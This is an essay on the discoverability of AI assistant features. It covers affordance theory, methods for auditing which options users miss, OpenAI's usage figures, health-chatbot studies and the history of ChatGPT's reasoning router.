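# Making AI Capabilities Discoverable to the People Who Use Them

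## What makes an option discoverable

In human–computer interaction, discoverability is how easily people can find out what a system lets them do. It has long been a problem for designers of menus, telephones and touchscreens. AI assistants that run on large language models have made the problem bigger, because one assistant can do many different things and most of them don't appear on the screen.

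A bookkeeper might keep the month's sales in a spreadsheet and have an AI assistant open in another window. The assistant can read the file, add up the sales by region, chart them and flag a figure that looks wrong, but she does not know this. She types the figures into the chat a dozen at a time and asks for a total. The totals are correct, so she has no reason to suspect there is a faster way.

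An option is anything that a person could bring about with an assistant's help, and an available option is one that the assistant would carry out if the person asked in the right way, whether or not the person knows of it. Analysing the whole file is an available option for the bookkeeper. For her to use it, five conditions have to hold:

1. The option exists. The assistant really would analyse the file.
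2. She notices it. A button, an earlier reply or a colleague's habit brings it to her mind that the assistant could take the whole file.
3. She understands it. She knows roughly what an analysis would give her, and that it would include the totals she wants.
4. She can carry it out. She knows how to attach the file, her subscription includes file analysis and her employer allows uploads.
5. She judges it worth using. Checking the assistant's work has to cost her less than the typing does.

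Each condition fails in a different way and needs a different fix. A tutorial on attaching files doesn't help someone who has never thought of attaching one, and a pop-up advertising the feature only annoys someone whose employer forbids uploads.

*A Survey of Software Learnability* (Grossman, Fitzmaurice and Attar, 2009) reports much the same failures among ten architecture students using AutoCAD, a technical drawing program, and sorts their difficulties into five types. Some students were unaware of a command, such as the one that mirrors a shape (condition two). Some knew that a tool existed but could not find its icon, and some found a command but could not work out how to use it. Both of these types mostly belong under condition four. Some knew of a quicker tool but did the job by hand anyway (condition five). The fifth type, which the researchers call task flow, does not fit neatly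 under any of the conditions. For example, a student knew that spacing six objects evenly would take several steps but did not know where to start. Lack of awareness troubled the least experienced students most. Ten students and one program are too few to show how common each failure is in general.

### Affordances and signifiers

The psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word *affordance* for what an environment offers an animal, good or bad. Water, for example, affords both drinking and drowning. McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, reduce Gibson's account to three properties. An affordance depends on what a particular actor can do, so a surface that supports a light animal may not support a heavy one. It exists whether or not the actor can perceive it, so a hidden door in a panelled room still affords passage. And it stays the same when the actor's needs and goals change. Gibson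 stressed this last property, writing, "The object offers what it does because it is what it is" (quoted in Kaptelinin and Nardi, 2012, *Affordances in HCI*).

In Gibson's sense, the bookkeeper's affordance depends only on the first and fourth conditions. If the assistant can read spreadsheets and she can attach one, the affordance exists, even if she has never noticed it and would not want it if she did. If she loses permission to upload files, the affordance disappears for her but remains for a colleague who has permission.

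Donald Norman brought the word "affordance" into design in his 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things* and changed its meaning. He included a thing's perceived as well as actual properties, and treated affordances as clues to how the thing works. McGrenere and Ho illustrate the difference with a door that has neither a handle nor a flat plate. For Gibson, the door affords opening to anyone able to open it, but in Norman's usage it lacks that affordance until something shows which way it moves.

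In *Affordance, Conventions, and Design*, Norman (1999) took the blame for the confusion that followed and explained that the book had been about *perceived* affordances, since a designer cares more about what users think they can do than about what they can actually do. In *Signifiers, not affordances*, Norman (2008) proposed the word *signifier* instead, for any perceivable cue that people can interpret, whether or not someone put it there on purpose. A crowd on a railway platform is an accidental signifier that the train has yet to arrive. An assistant has deliberate signifiers, such as a paper-clip icon for attaching files, and accidental ones, such as a chart in a colleague's report with a note that the assistant drew it.

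McGrenere and Ho objected that the original definition merged the job of making a thing useful, by giving it the functions people need, with the job of conveying that use to them. In the bookkeeper's case, somebody has done the first job well but hardly anybody has done the second, and this is hard to describe when one term covers both. In 2000, McGrenere and Ho thought their field attended to usability at the expense of usefulness. With AI assistants, usability seems to be the one neglected.

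Kaptelinin and Nardi doubt that Gibson's concept of affordances suits technology at all. Gibson was explaining how animals perceive their surroundings, and his theory does little to explain tools that stand between a person and the world, or how one generation teaches the next to use them. Kaptelinin and Nardi would rebuild the concept around action through cultural means, such as language. This is a fair point about assistants, because people use them through language, and their skill with it depends on their schooling and the examples they have seen. But it doesn't undermine the distinction between what is possible and what is indicated, which we need to describe what the bookkeeper is missing.

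McGrenere and Ho also amend Gibson, who implied that an affordance either exists or does not. They propose that affordances vary by degree, both in how easy the action is for a given person and in how clear the information about it is. If an assistant can analyse a spreadsheet only after the user has converted the file and pasted in a page of instructions, the affordance exists but is very weak.

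### Hidden and false affordances

Gaver (1991), in *Technology Affordances*, had already pulled the two questions apart and crossed them in a table. Filled in for an assistant, it looks like this:

| | The action is possible | The action is not possible |
|---|---|---|
| Something indicates it | Perceptible affordance: a paper-clip button attaches a file, and the assistant reads the file | False affordance: the assistant offers to email the finished chart but has no access to email |
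| Nothing indicates it | Hidden affordance: the assistant can find duplicate invoices in the file, but no button, example or reply mentions this | Correct rejection: the assistant cannot pay the invoices, nothing suggests that it can, and nobody tries |

Gaver illustrates a missed affordance with a set of onscreen buttons that users could tailor to their own needs. People understood at once that they could press the buttons with a mouse, but did not start altering them. The buttons' developers concluded that users needed a "tailoring culture" around them. Gaver pointed instead to the buttons' appearance. A raised, solid-looking shape suggests pressing but doesn't show that it has parts a person could change. Smartphones have many similar cases. *GhostUI* (2026), a study of gestures that mobile apps accept without any visual cue, sorts them into six types and points out that finding them all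 means trying every gesture on every element of the screen.

McGrenere and Ho object to the term "false affordance" because no affordance exists in that case, and only the information is false. They are right, and the correction is practical because it places the fault in the cue. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that model responses sometimes include claims to abilities the model lacks, so with assistants the cue may be a sentence as well as an icon.

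The two cells in each row of the table look the same to the user. The bookkeeper sees nothing about duplicate invoices or paying invoices, so she has no reason to expect that the assistant can handle one but not the other. She can only find out by trying. If a few early attempts fail and she sensibly stops experimenting, she avoids making impossible requests but also misses the hidden affordances.

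Trying things is easier when one step leads to the next. Gaver calls affordances *sequential* when acting on one reveals information about another. A person can see that a door handle is graspable. Grasping it and pressing a little reveals by touch that it turns, and the hand is then in position to pull and find out whether the door opens. The scroll box on the early Macintosh worked similarly. Grabbing it was likely to move it, which showed the user that it could be dragged. The scrollbar in the Smalltalk-80 programming system offered nothing to grab. Users had to move the cursor over the bar until the cursor turned into an arrow and then press a mouse button, which nothing they had done so far suggested.

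An assistant can offer such a sequence too. Someone attaches a file, the assistant lists its columns and mentions that two of them contain gaps, and the person asks about the gaps. But this only happens if the person attaches a file first. The bookkeeper types her figures as text and gets text back, so she never sees the reply that would have shown her more of what the assistant can do.

### Discoverability, findability and learnability

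A discoverable option is an available option that a person who would benefit from it is likely to notice and understand without outside help. Discoverability therefore requires the first of the five conditions and depends on the second and third, but the person may still be unable to carry the option out. The option can be a system, a feature or a single interaction. For example, the bookkeeper might not discover that her spreadsheet program contains an assistant, that the assistant analyses files, or that dragging a file onto the window attaches it.

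Because the definition depends on what is likely for a person, the same design can be discoverable for some people and obscure to others. *Touching Data* (2018) tested two tablet programs for exploring charts, Vizable and Tangere. Three of the eight people who used Vizable first found that a swipe filters the data, compared with seven of the eight who used it after Tangere. The pattern was reversed for Tangere, where all eight people who used it first found that a tap selects data, but only five of the eight who used it second did. The groups were tiny, and the researchers had trouble agreeing on what counted as a discovery because people often set off one gesture while attempting another. Even so, the difference between three and seven with the same software suggests that discoverability is not a fixed property of a design.

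*Findability* is narrower. Findlater and McGrenere (2007), in *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, define it as the speed with which a user can locate a function that she knows exists. They contrast it with awareness, the degree to which a user notices and can recall the other functions, and they showed that improving one can reduce the other. They studied thirty people with almost no experience of PowerPoint. One group had the full menus and toolbars, 260 commands, throughout. Another did a simple task with only 44 commands, then moved to the full set for a harder one. The people who started with 44 commands located functions faster but were less aware of the advanced features. A third version, which left the blocked commands visible but marked, offered little advantage over either. Simplifying an assistant's screen may well involve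 the same trade-off, making people less aware of options they have not yet come across.

*Learnability* is how easily people become able to use a system and then improve over time. The word has had no settled meaning, and 45 of the 88 papers in which Grossman and colleagues found it left it undefined. They distinguish initial learnability, which is how well someone performs early on, from extended learnability, which is how performance changes with use. MIT CSAIL's *Lecture 3 Learnability* offers the equation "Learning = Discovery + Understanding", which makes discovery part of learning. Still, an option can be easy to learn but hard to discover, or the reverse. A swipe takes a second to learn once somebody demonstrates it, but may otherwise go undiscovered for years. Norman (2015) complained in *Apple's products are getting harder to use* that in many situations users of devices with such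 gestures must simply have memorised the action. A menu item labelled "Pivot table" is easy to notice but slow to master.

### The empty text box

Norman recalls in *Design as Communication* that a major aim of graphical interfaces was to make every possible command visible, so that people could discover what to do by looking. Greyed-out menu items even show commands that exist but don't currently apply. The older command line gave users few or no cues about what they could do, but experts often preferred it because they had memorized the commands and found the buttons slow and cluttered, as McGrenere and Ho point out.

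Like a command line, a chat assistant's text box has one clear signifier, which means "type here". That signifier is the same for every option, so it cannot help anyone tell one option from another. A command line at least rejects commands it does not recognise, whereas a text box accepts any sentence, including requests the assistant cannot fulfil. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, describes the move to chat interfaces as replacing visible scaffolding with an unbounded space of expression.

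No menu could list everything people might ask an assistant to do. PowerPoint's designers could list its commands because they had written them, but people make up an assistant's tasks as they go, by combining a request, a source and an audience that no designer foresaw. Example prompts help a little, but in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues judged that the ones on ChatGPT's opening page were often too coarse for a user to build a concrete plan on. *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026) describes another remedy, a prototype chat that can answer "what can I do here?", together with a library of guided tours that people can browse without having to think of a question first. The library matters for users like the bookkeeper, who has no reason to ask because the totals keep coming back correct.

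Once a person sits down to type, they still face what Subramonyam and colleagues call the *gulf of envisioning*, the distance between a first, vague intention and a prompt that anticipates what the model can do with it. Earlier work on interfaces described a gulf of execution, between what a user intends and the actions a system offers, and a gulf of evaluation, between what the system puts out and what the user can make of it. Both accounts took the intention as given. Someone who clicks "Bold," for example, has already decided to make a word bold. A language model removes most of the work of specifying actions, and forming the intention becomes the hard part.

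"Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning" divides the gulf into three gaps. The capability gap is not knowing how to turn a goal into a task the model can do. The instruction gap is not knowing how to word that task. The intentionality gap is not knowing what to expect of the result, and so having no standard to judge it by. The paper's example is a retirement toast. "Write a toast for Taylor" gets something generic. A good request would mention the friendship, the length, the humour and the golf, but the user has to think of these beforehand. The user could instead ask for a draft and improve it, but people tend to fix on the first version they see and polish it. Similarly, the bookkeeper might type "analyse this file" when she needs a list of customers whose orders have dropped since the spring.

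The argument is theoretical and rests on research in cognitive psychology and an analysis of three existing interfaces. Later work with a spreadsheet agent lends it some support. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes PISTA, a system that helps users formulate a task at the start and asks them questions along the way. The gulf persisted after the task had begun, and the researchers concluded that people also need help expressing the changes they want. They add that their aids assume users know their goals, so the aids would not help someone who has never thought of the task. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls for interfaces that make models easier to guide and models that understand their users better. A model that can interpret clumsy wording should narrow the instruction gap. It may also widen the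 capability gap, because each new ability adds to what a user would have to imagine, while the text box looks the same.

Subramonyam and colleagues use "capability" in their own sense when they describe that gap, and the word has two other senses that are easy to confuse. *Model capability* is what an AI system can do when someone tests it on its own. *Human capability* is what a person can actually achieve, given their means, knowledge and circumstances. A new release that scores higher on spreadsheet problems has more model capability from the day it comes out, but if the bookkeeper keeps typing in her sales figures a dozen at a time, her human capability has not changed.

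## Measuring what users miss

A designer can use an audit to find out how many people are in the bookkeeper's position. For each option, the designer starts with the people who would benefit from it and counts how many notice it, understand it, try it and succeed with it.

The first step is to list what the assistant can do. No such list would be complete, so auditors have to sample. They can watch people work, collect the tasks that take longest, and check whether the assistant would do each one if asked well. Auditors should run this check on the accounts those people use, since a capability that works only on a developer's account isn't available to them.

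The next step, estimating who would benefit, is the hardest. It is better to count people who already do the task a slower way, such as anyone who has pasted long columns of numbers into the chat in the past month, than everyone with an account. A receptionist who never adds up figures loses nothing by not knowing about spreadsheet analysis. Chat records will miss someone who uses a pocket calculator and never opens the assistant, so the auditors also need interviews or a survey. They will probably end up with a range for the number of people, and should do the later calculations for both ends of it.

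The auditors also have to decide in advance what counts as noticing, understanding and succeeding. *Touching Data* counted a tablet gesture as discovered only if the person consciously acknowledged it after first using it or used it again. The same rule would work for an assistant. A person who understands an option should be able to say roughly what they would get from it. Success should mean a correct result that the person can use.

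Suppose that 400 people at a company would save time if the assistant analysed their spreadsheets, and that it would do so for any of them who asked properly. An audit of this invented company might find:

| Stage | People | Share of the previous stage | Share of the 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would benefit | 400 | | 100% |
| Notice the option | 120 | 30% | 30% |
| Understand it | 80 | 66.7% | 20% |
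| Try it | 50 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Succeed | 35 | 70% | 8.75% |

Availability is 100%, but effective reach, the share of potential beneficiaries who succeed, is under 9%. Of the 365 people who drop out, 280 never notice the option, so a better tutorial would not help them.

Effective reach is the product of the four rates in the third column, so the table gives a rough idea of what each repair could achieve. If everyone who tried the option succeeded, 50 people would benefit instead of 35. If twice as many people noticed it and the other rates stayed the same, 70 would. The second estimate is probably too high, because the first 120 people may have noticed the option because they were curious or badly needed it, and the next 120 may be less inclined to try it.

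Thirty people understand the option but don't use it. Some of them may have good reasons, such as not wanting to send clients' figures to an outside company, so not every dropout is a fault in the design. The auditors need to ask them why.

### OpenAI's figures on the capability overhang

OpenAI has tried to measure a similar loss among its own customers, using activity logs. Its *AI for self empowerment* (January 2026) defines the *capability overhang* as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (January 2026) defines it as the gap between what the tools can do and how typical users use them. OpenAI's figures are about use, which differs from value because people can use a tool heavily and get little from it.

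To measure how deeply people use ChatGPT, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while working on a problem, before it answers. Harder questions usually take more of them. The analysts compared only subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, so that everyone had the same access to reasoning models. The user at the 95th percentile, whom OpenAI calls a typical power user, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many as the typical Plus user.

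OpenAI also found that among people active that month on ChatGPT Enterprise, the plan for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search. These percentages come from *The state of enterprise AI 2025 report* (2025), which draws on usage logs and a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. They are closer to an audit than the token counts are, because they concern particular options, but they lack the audit's starting number, which is the number of people who would benefit. They also depend partly on how long people had had their accounts, because people use more of a product as they gain experience.

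OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*, published in August 2026, ranks business customers each month by output tokens per active user, meaning the amount of text and code the models produce for each person. It compares the top 10%, or "frontier firms", with typical firms between the 45th and 55th percentiles. In June, frontier firms generated 8.3 times as many tokens per user as typical firms, up from 2.6 times in January. Each week, 21% of active users at frontier firms used plugins, which connect an assistant to a company's data and tools. At typical firms, 9% did.

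This evidence shows that some people and firms use the products far more than others, but not that the rest are missing something. A telephone company's 95th-percentile customer also talks for much longer than its median customer, which isn't evidence that the median customer is missing out. Comparing two groups of users can't measure how much more the system could do for either group. OpenAI concedes that its measure is an imperfect proxy that doesn't capture the most the technology can do, but argues that it understates the overhang because it leaves out the most advanced subscribers. The measure could just as well overstate the overhang if most people have few hard questions to ask.

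Token counts also measure effort rather than benefit. Someone who asks for the same chart ten times because the first nine were wrong uses more tokens than someone who gets it right away. OpenAI acknowledges that a short response can be highly valuable and a long one may add little. ChatGPT's model router, which can choose a model for the user, also affects the count. The difference between effort and benefit matters a good deal for interpreting the growth from 2.6 to 8.3. By June, Codex, the company's agent for coding and other long tasks, was producing 64% of business customers' output tokens, and OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) explains that such work typically generates more output because it involves many steps. A firm that moved a few jobs to agents could therefore climb the ranking quickly, whether or not its employees had learned much about what the tools can do.

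*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a working paper that OpenAI released with the firm figures, matched ChatGPT Enterprise accounts to the finances of American public companies. After adjusting for firm size and other characteristics, it found no meaningful association between revenue per employee and either output tokens per employee or messages per active user. *OpenAI's 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn't address the biggest question* (Forlini, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, points out that the revenue figures date from before the employees began using ChatGPT, and asks why the study did not cover the period afterwards. The result therefore concerns whether firms with higher revenue per employee went on to use more AI, not whether using AI raised their revenue. Chatterji and colleagues also acknowledge that the result is statistically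 imprecise. Neither this result nor the token figures can prove whether AI pays.

OpenAI sells usage, and it employs three of the working paper's five authors and paid the other two as contractors. *Ending the Capability Overhang* also offers governments OpenAI's help with closing the gap. These interests don't make the numbers false, and nobody outside the company could have produced them, but they are a reason to be wary when OpenAI picks a measure on which more use always looks better.

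### Why people leave an option unused

Four people who have never used a data analysis feature look the same in the logs, even though their reasons differ. One doesn't know the feature exists, and is the only one a more visible button would help. Another writes contracts and has no data to analyse. A third knows about the feature, but checking its results would take longer than doing the sums. The fourth once saw a chatbot invent a figure and won't trust one with accounts.

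Ignorance is a likely explanation for unused features. According to *The Invisible Mentor* (2025), people who use programs with many features routinely stick to a small part of them because of deep menus, unfamiliar terms and a lack of guidance, and they rarely find new tools, mostly doing so unsystematically. But people also give up on products they know well. In *Beyond the Hype*, Joy, Ammari and Sheehan (2025) interviewed nine people who had bought early AI assistants such as the Rabbit R1, a pocket device that was supposed to order taxis and food. Marketing had drawn them in, and they often became frustrated or stopped using the products when their expectations weren't met. Nine early adopters are too few to show how common this is, but their experience suggests that not every inactive user needs a tutorial.

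Lack of need is just as hard to see from outside. TechInformed, a technology news site, cites a nationally representative American survey in which nearly 60% of the firms that used AI used it in only one to three business functions. Some of those firms may have overlooked worthwhile uses in other functions, while others may have looked and found none.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks the product is the problem. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, he notes that 80% of ChatGPT's users sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day, and that most people who know what it is and how to use it have not made it a daily habit. To Evans, talk of a capability gap looks like a way to avoid admitting that ChatGPT lacks a clear *product-market fit*, meaning it doesn't yet meet a need many people have. A better model may not help someone who can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT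 this week.

This usefully puts the burden of proof on the company instead of its customers. Still, message counts have much the same weakness as token counts. Some valuable tasks come up once a year, and a person who gets help with a tax return and then stays away until the next spring has not necessarily been let down. Evans also allows that people may be stuck at the empty text box, which he calls the blank screen problem. So his figures fit both a product people don't need and one whose uses they can't see. OpenAI has since argued that agents are finding their market among office workers, citing a 108-fold rise in weekly Codex users in legal departments between February and the summer of 2026. But a rise that steep can start from a very small base, and it doesn't explain why the remaining lawyers stay away.

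### Tests that separate ignorance from lack of interest

Asking people directly what they know is hard, because a question such as "Did you know that the assistant can analyse a whole file?" reveals the feature, and some will say yes to avoid looking foolish. Wu, Reyes and colleagues (2021), in *When Can Accessibility Help?*, avoided this in a survey about smartphone accessibility features, such as larger text. They began with situations that did not mention any feature, such as what people would do if their sight deteriorated and they had trouble reading their phone. They then asked how to make the content on the screen larger.

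Of the 100 Americans who answered, 15.7% would have looked for a solution on the phone, and 12.1% named the most effective setting. On average, 10.3% of the answers to the later, more direct questions named a correct setting, although the two sets of questions did not cover exactly the same features. Most people apparently did not know the settings, because if they had merely failed to think of them, the more direct questions should have produced many more correct answers.

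Unprompted recall can underestimate what people know. Many of the people Wu and colleagues surveyed said they would see a doctor or an optician, which the researchers accept can be sensible. Someone who doesn't mention the phone may still know about the setting. The auditors should therefore follow up with a recognition test, showing people a list of options and asking which ones they have come across.

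A list that asks users which options they know should include a few that don't exist, to show how many people are guessing. Suppose that 30% claim to know the real option and 10% claim to know an invented one. If people who don't know the real option claim it at the same 10% rate, the share *k* who truly know it satisfies *k* + 0.10(1 − *k*) = 0.30, which gives about 22%. Users who recognise an option but did not recall it need a reminder at the right moment. If they recall it, can explain it and still don't use it, they have some other reason, and more advertising is unlikely to change their minds.

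What people say they know may differ from what they do, so it also helps to watch them work. The auditors could give the bookkeeper a file with 3,000 rows and ask for sales by region, without mentioning that the assistant can read files. The task should be tedious enough by hand that a person who knew the quicker way would use it. If she starts typing figures into the chat, the auditors let her continue for a while, ask why she chose that method, and then tell her she can attach files and give her a second one. If she attaches it, she had either not known about the option or not thought of it. If she tries to attach it and fails, her difficulty is in using the option. If she keeps typing, she has a preference or a worry that no log would have shown.

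We still learn little from a session like this about ordinary weeks, when nobody hands out suitable tasks. The best way to study those is to tell some users about the option at random. An assistant's developer might pick 2,000 people who seem likely to benefit, tell a random half that the assistant can analyse whole files, and send the other half a message of the same length about something unrelated. Because the split is random, the two groups should have similar needs, budgets and doubts. If 180 people in the first group and 60 in the second use file analysis over the next month, about 120 people used it because of the message.

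Many of the 820 others in the first group will never have read the message, so not all of them are uninterested. If only 400 people opened it, the 120 extra users are 30% of those it reached, assuming it had no effect on people who didn't open it. A short questionnaire can ask readers who did not take up the option whether the reason was need, cost, trust or a failed attempt. To find out whether the message did more than produce clicks, the developer should check after a few months whether people still use the option and whether their work has become quicker or more accurate. The second group can have the useful message when the trial is over.

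### When people use the assistant and still miss the answer

In the invented company, most of the loss happens at noticing. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave people an assistant and told them to use it, so noticing was not an issue. The study appeared as a preprint in April 2025 and in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine. Participants had to choose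 a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well at choosing the course of action, and its odds of identifying a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Giving people the models therefore did not help them, even though the models performed better on their own.

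Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations to find out where answers were lost. A relevant condition came up in 65.7% of the conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% of those with Llama 3 and 73.2% of those with Command R+. These rates were 18 to 32 percentage points lower than the same models achieved when given the full scenario, partly because people left out information. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only some of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

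The larger loss came between the conversation and the final answer. For every model, more than 30% of cases had a relevant condition in the chat but not in what the person wrote down. The models' suggestions were part of the problem. They averaged 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those were correct. The conditions people wrote down were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. A correct suggestion listed among wrong ones is rather like a hidden affordance, because nothing marks it as the one to use.

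The researchers also tried replacing the human participants with language models playing patients, which would make such tests far cheaper. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions in 60.7% of cases, but their success on a given scenario was unrelated to people's. An audit with these simulated patients would have estimated the loss at about 34 percentage points, while the loss with real people was more than 60.

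The percentages may not hold for people who are really ill or for newer models. The participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more fully or read the replies more carefully. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using models released that spring. None was a reasoning model, and all were more than two and a half years old by December 2026. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether their users will get better results.

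Newer experiments suggest that an assistant can reduce at least the first loss, of information that never reaches the model, by asking users for that information. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five agents that Google had built on its Gemini models. One agent let the user lead the conversation, as most chatbots do, and the other four gathered more symptoms before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among people who later reported a doctor's diagnosis, the four interviewing agents were on average 27.57% more accurate than the user-led one. Whether they followed the questions taught in medical schools or chose their own made no clear difference.

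These people had real symptoms, which answers one of the doubts about the Oxford-led study by Bean and colleagues. But Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list of up to five diagnoses, not what the person concluded from it, so their results don't measure the larger loss. The user-led agent ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, itself now an old model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between what patients first say and what a model needs to know the *preformulation gap*, and proposes testing whether models ask the key questions before they answer. The idea is old in medicine. In a 1975 study that the paper cites, doctors reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after only reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history.

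People who know the subject seem to get much more from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Unlike the British public, the students knew which details mattered and could judge a suggested diagnosis. The two studies also used different cases and models, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human experts, concludes that simply pairing a person with an AI often gives worse results than the stronger of the two alone.

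Many studies don't measure results. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on health chatbots, found that the evidence on symptom checking rested largely on what people said they intended to do, rather than on whether they followed the advice or sought care. Observed use can also mislead if an audit counts every accepted answer as a success. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions with help from a model that, without their knowledge, was wrong on some of the questions. The help made the physicians more accurate overall, but it also led some of them to accept wrong answers.

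## Deciding whether to show an option, use it automatically or leave it out

An audit may turn up more missed options than would fit on a screen, so the designer has to decide whether to show each one, have the assistant apply it automatically, or keep it hidden but available to people who ask for it.

Suppose the bookkeeper's assistant can flag figures that look wrong. A "Check for errors" button leaves the decision to her, and once she has used it, she will know to ask for the same check elsewhere. But she has to notice the button first. If the assistant automatically checks every figure she types, she benefits immediately and has nothing to learn. But she may get warnings about correct figures, and she may never realise that the assistant could check a whole file. Keeping the check out of view avoids the extra button and the false alarms, but most people who need the check will go without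 it.

### The ChatGPT model picker and router

OpenAI has gone back and forth between letting ChatGPT users choose reasoning from a menu and applying it automatically. Reasoning tends to help with hard questions, but it can take minutes.

Until August 2025, people who wanted reasoning generally had to pick a suitable model from a menu, and the names were little help. A paying user might have to choose among 4o, 4.1, 4.5, o3, o4-mini and o4-mini-high.

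On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and replaced most of that menu with a router, a program that sends each message to either a fast model or a reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), the router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on records of when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and which answers were correct. Paying users could still select the reasoning model themselves.

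Three days later, Willison (2025) quoted figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The share of people who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. So before the router, more than nine in ten Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a typical day, even though they were paying for ChatGPT.

The router may not account for the whole rise. The launch was big news, and some subscribers will have selected the new reasoning model by hand out of curiosity. The figures also count people rather than questions, so one routed message was enough to include someone. Still, it is hard to think of anything else that could have increased use sevenfold within days among free users, hardly any of whom had used reasoning before.

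Goldman (2025) reported in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users were angry. Part of the complaint was that OpenAI had withdrawn the older models without notice, which Willison (2025) recorded in another post. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that some people also considered the routing itself opaque and unreliable, and suspected OpenAI of sending costly requests to cheaper models. On 12 August, OpenAI let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking", and brought GPT-4o back for all paying users. It also let people see which model had produced an answer by hovering over the button that regenerates it, so the automatic choice had a signifier, though only after the answer appeared.

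On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching ChatGPT users to reasoning if they were on the free plan or Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* give the reason as "To maximize choice". Free users would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could "still choose" reasoning from a tools menu. The word "still" suggests that the menu entry already existed, and if so, the change added no new option. It did spare people who preferred a quick answer from waiting for a slow one.

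Other accounts of the change give less flattering reasons. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites an unnamed source who told WIRED that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users because reasoning models took so long. That claim rests on one source and came without a figure. Reasoning also costs OpenAI more. The company told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that it might bring routing back for them once the technology improved. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* suggests that OpenAI was counting on many free users not to check which model they had.

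Subscribers to the more expensive plans lost automatic switching more gradually. In March 2026, OpenAI moved it into a "Configure" menu. In June it renamed the reasoning levels "Medium", "High" and "Extra High" and dropped a lighter level that, according to TheWinCentral, fewer than 1% of paying subscribers had used. In August it gave free and Go users a "Think" button and Plus and Pro subscribers a slider. On 14 September it ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro as well, except when ChatGPT switches for safety.

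At the end of October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed automatic thinking as a setting on the Business plan, while people on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans had to choose for themselves. The choice is easier to see than it was in early 2025, because the web version now has it in the box where people type. GPT-6, which reached ChatGPT in October, can also shorten the wait by starting to answer while it is still thinking and adding more later. Some of the automation has moved into the models. For example, GPT-5.1 Instant, from November 2025, did a little extra reasoning on harder questions without switching to another model.

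A menu entry reached few people and automation reached more, but the case doesn't show that anyone learned the option existed. A free user whose question was routed to the reasoning model got a slower and perhaps better answer, but could easily have missed why. If routing had taught people about reasoning, a larger share of free users should have selected it by hand in January 2026, after the December change, than the under 1% who used it before August. OpenAI could check this in its logs.

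We also can't tell from the figures whether people were better off. To find out, OpenAI would have to send a random half of the hard questions to the reasoning model and compare the two halves by how often people got a correct answer, how often they gave up waiting and whether they came back.

The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have educated its users instead, because other software has taught them that faster is better. ChatGPT's "Answer now" button, which cuts the thinking short, is useful to someone who wants to convert ounces to grams, so The Decoder goes too far in criticising it as useful only for keeping people active. It is harder to help the people who most need a slow answer, because they may not know that their question is hard and can't find out from a button or a slider.

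### Crowded software and simpler versions

Unlike an empty text box, office software showed so many functions that critics called it bloated. McGrenere and Moore (2000), in *Are We All In the Same "Bloat"?*, examined this criticism with 53 Microsoft Word 97 users from a range of occupations. Using printed pictures of Word's screen, they asked each person whether they knew what each of 265 functions did and whether they used it. To discourage guessing, they warned participants that they would sometimes have to describe a function they said they knew.

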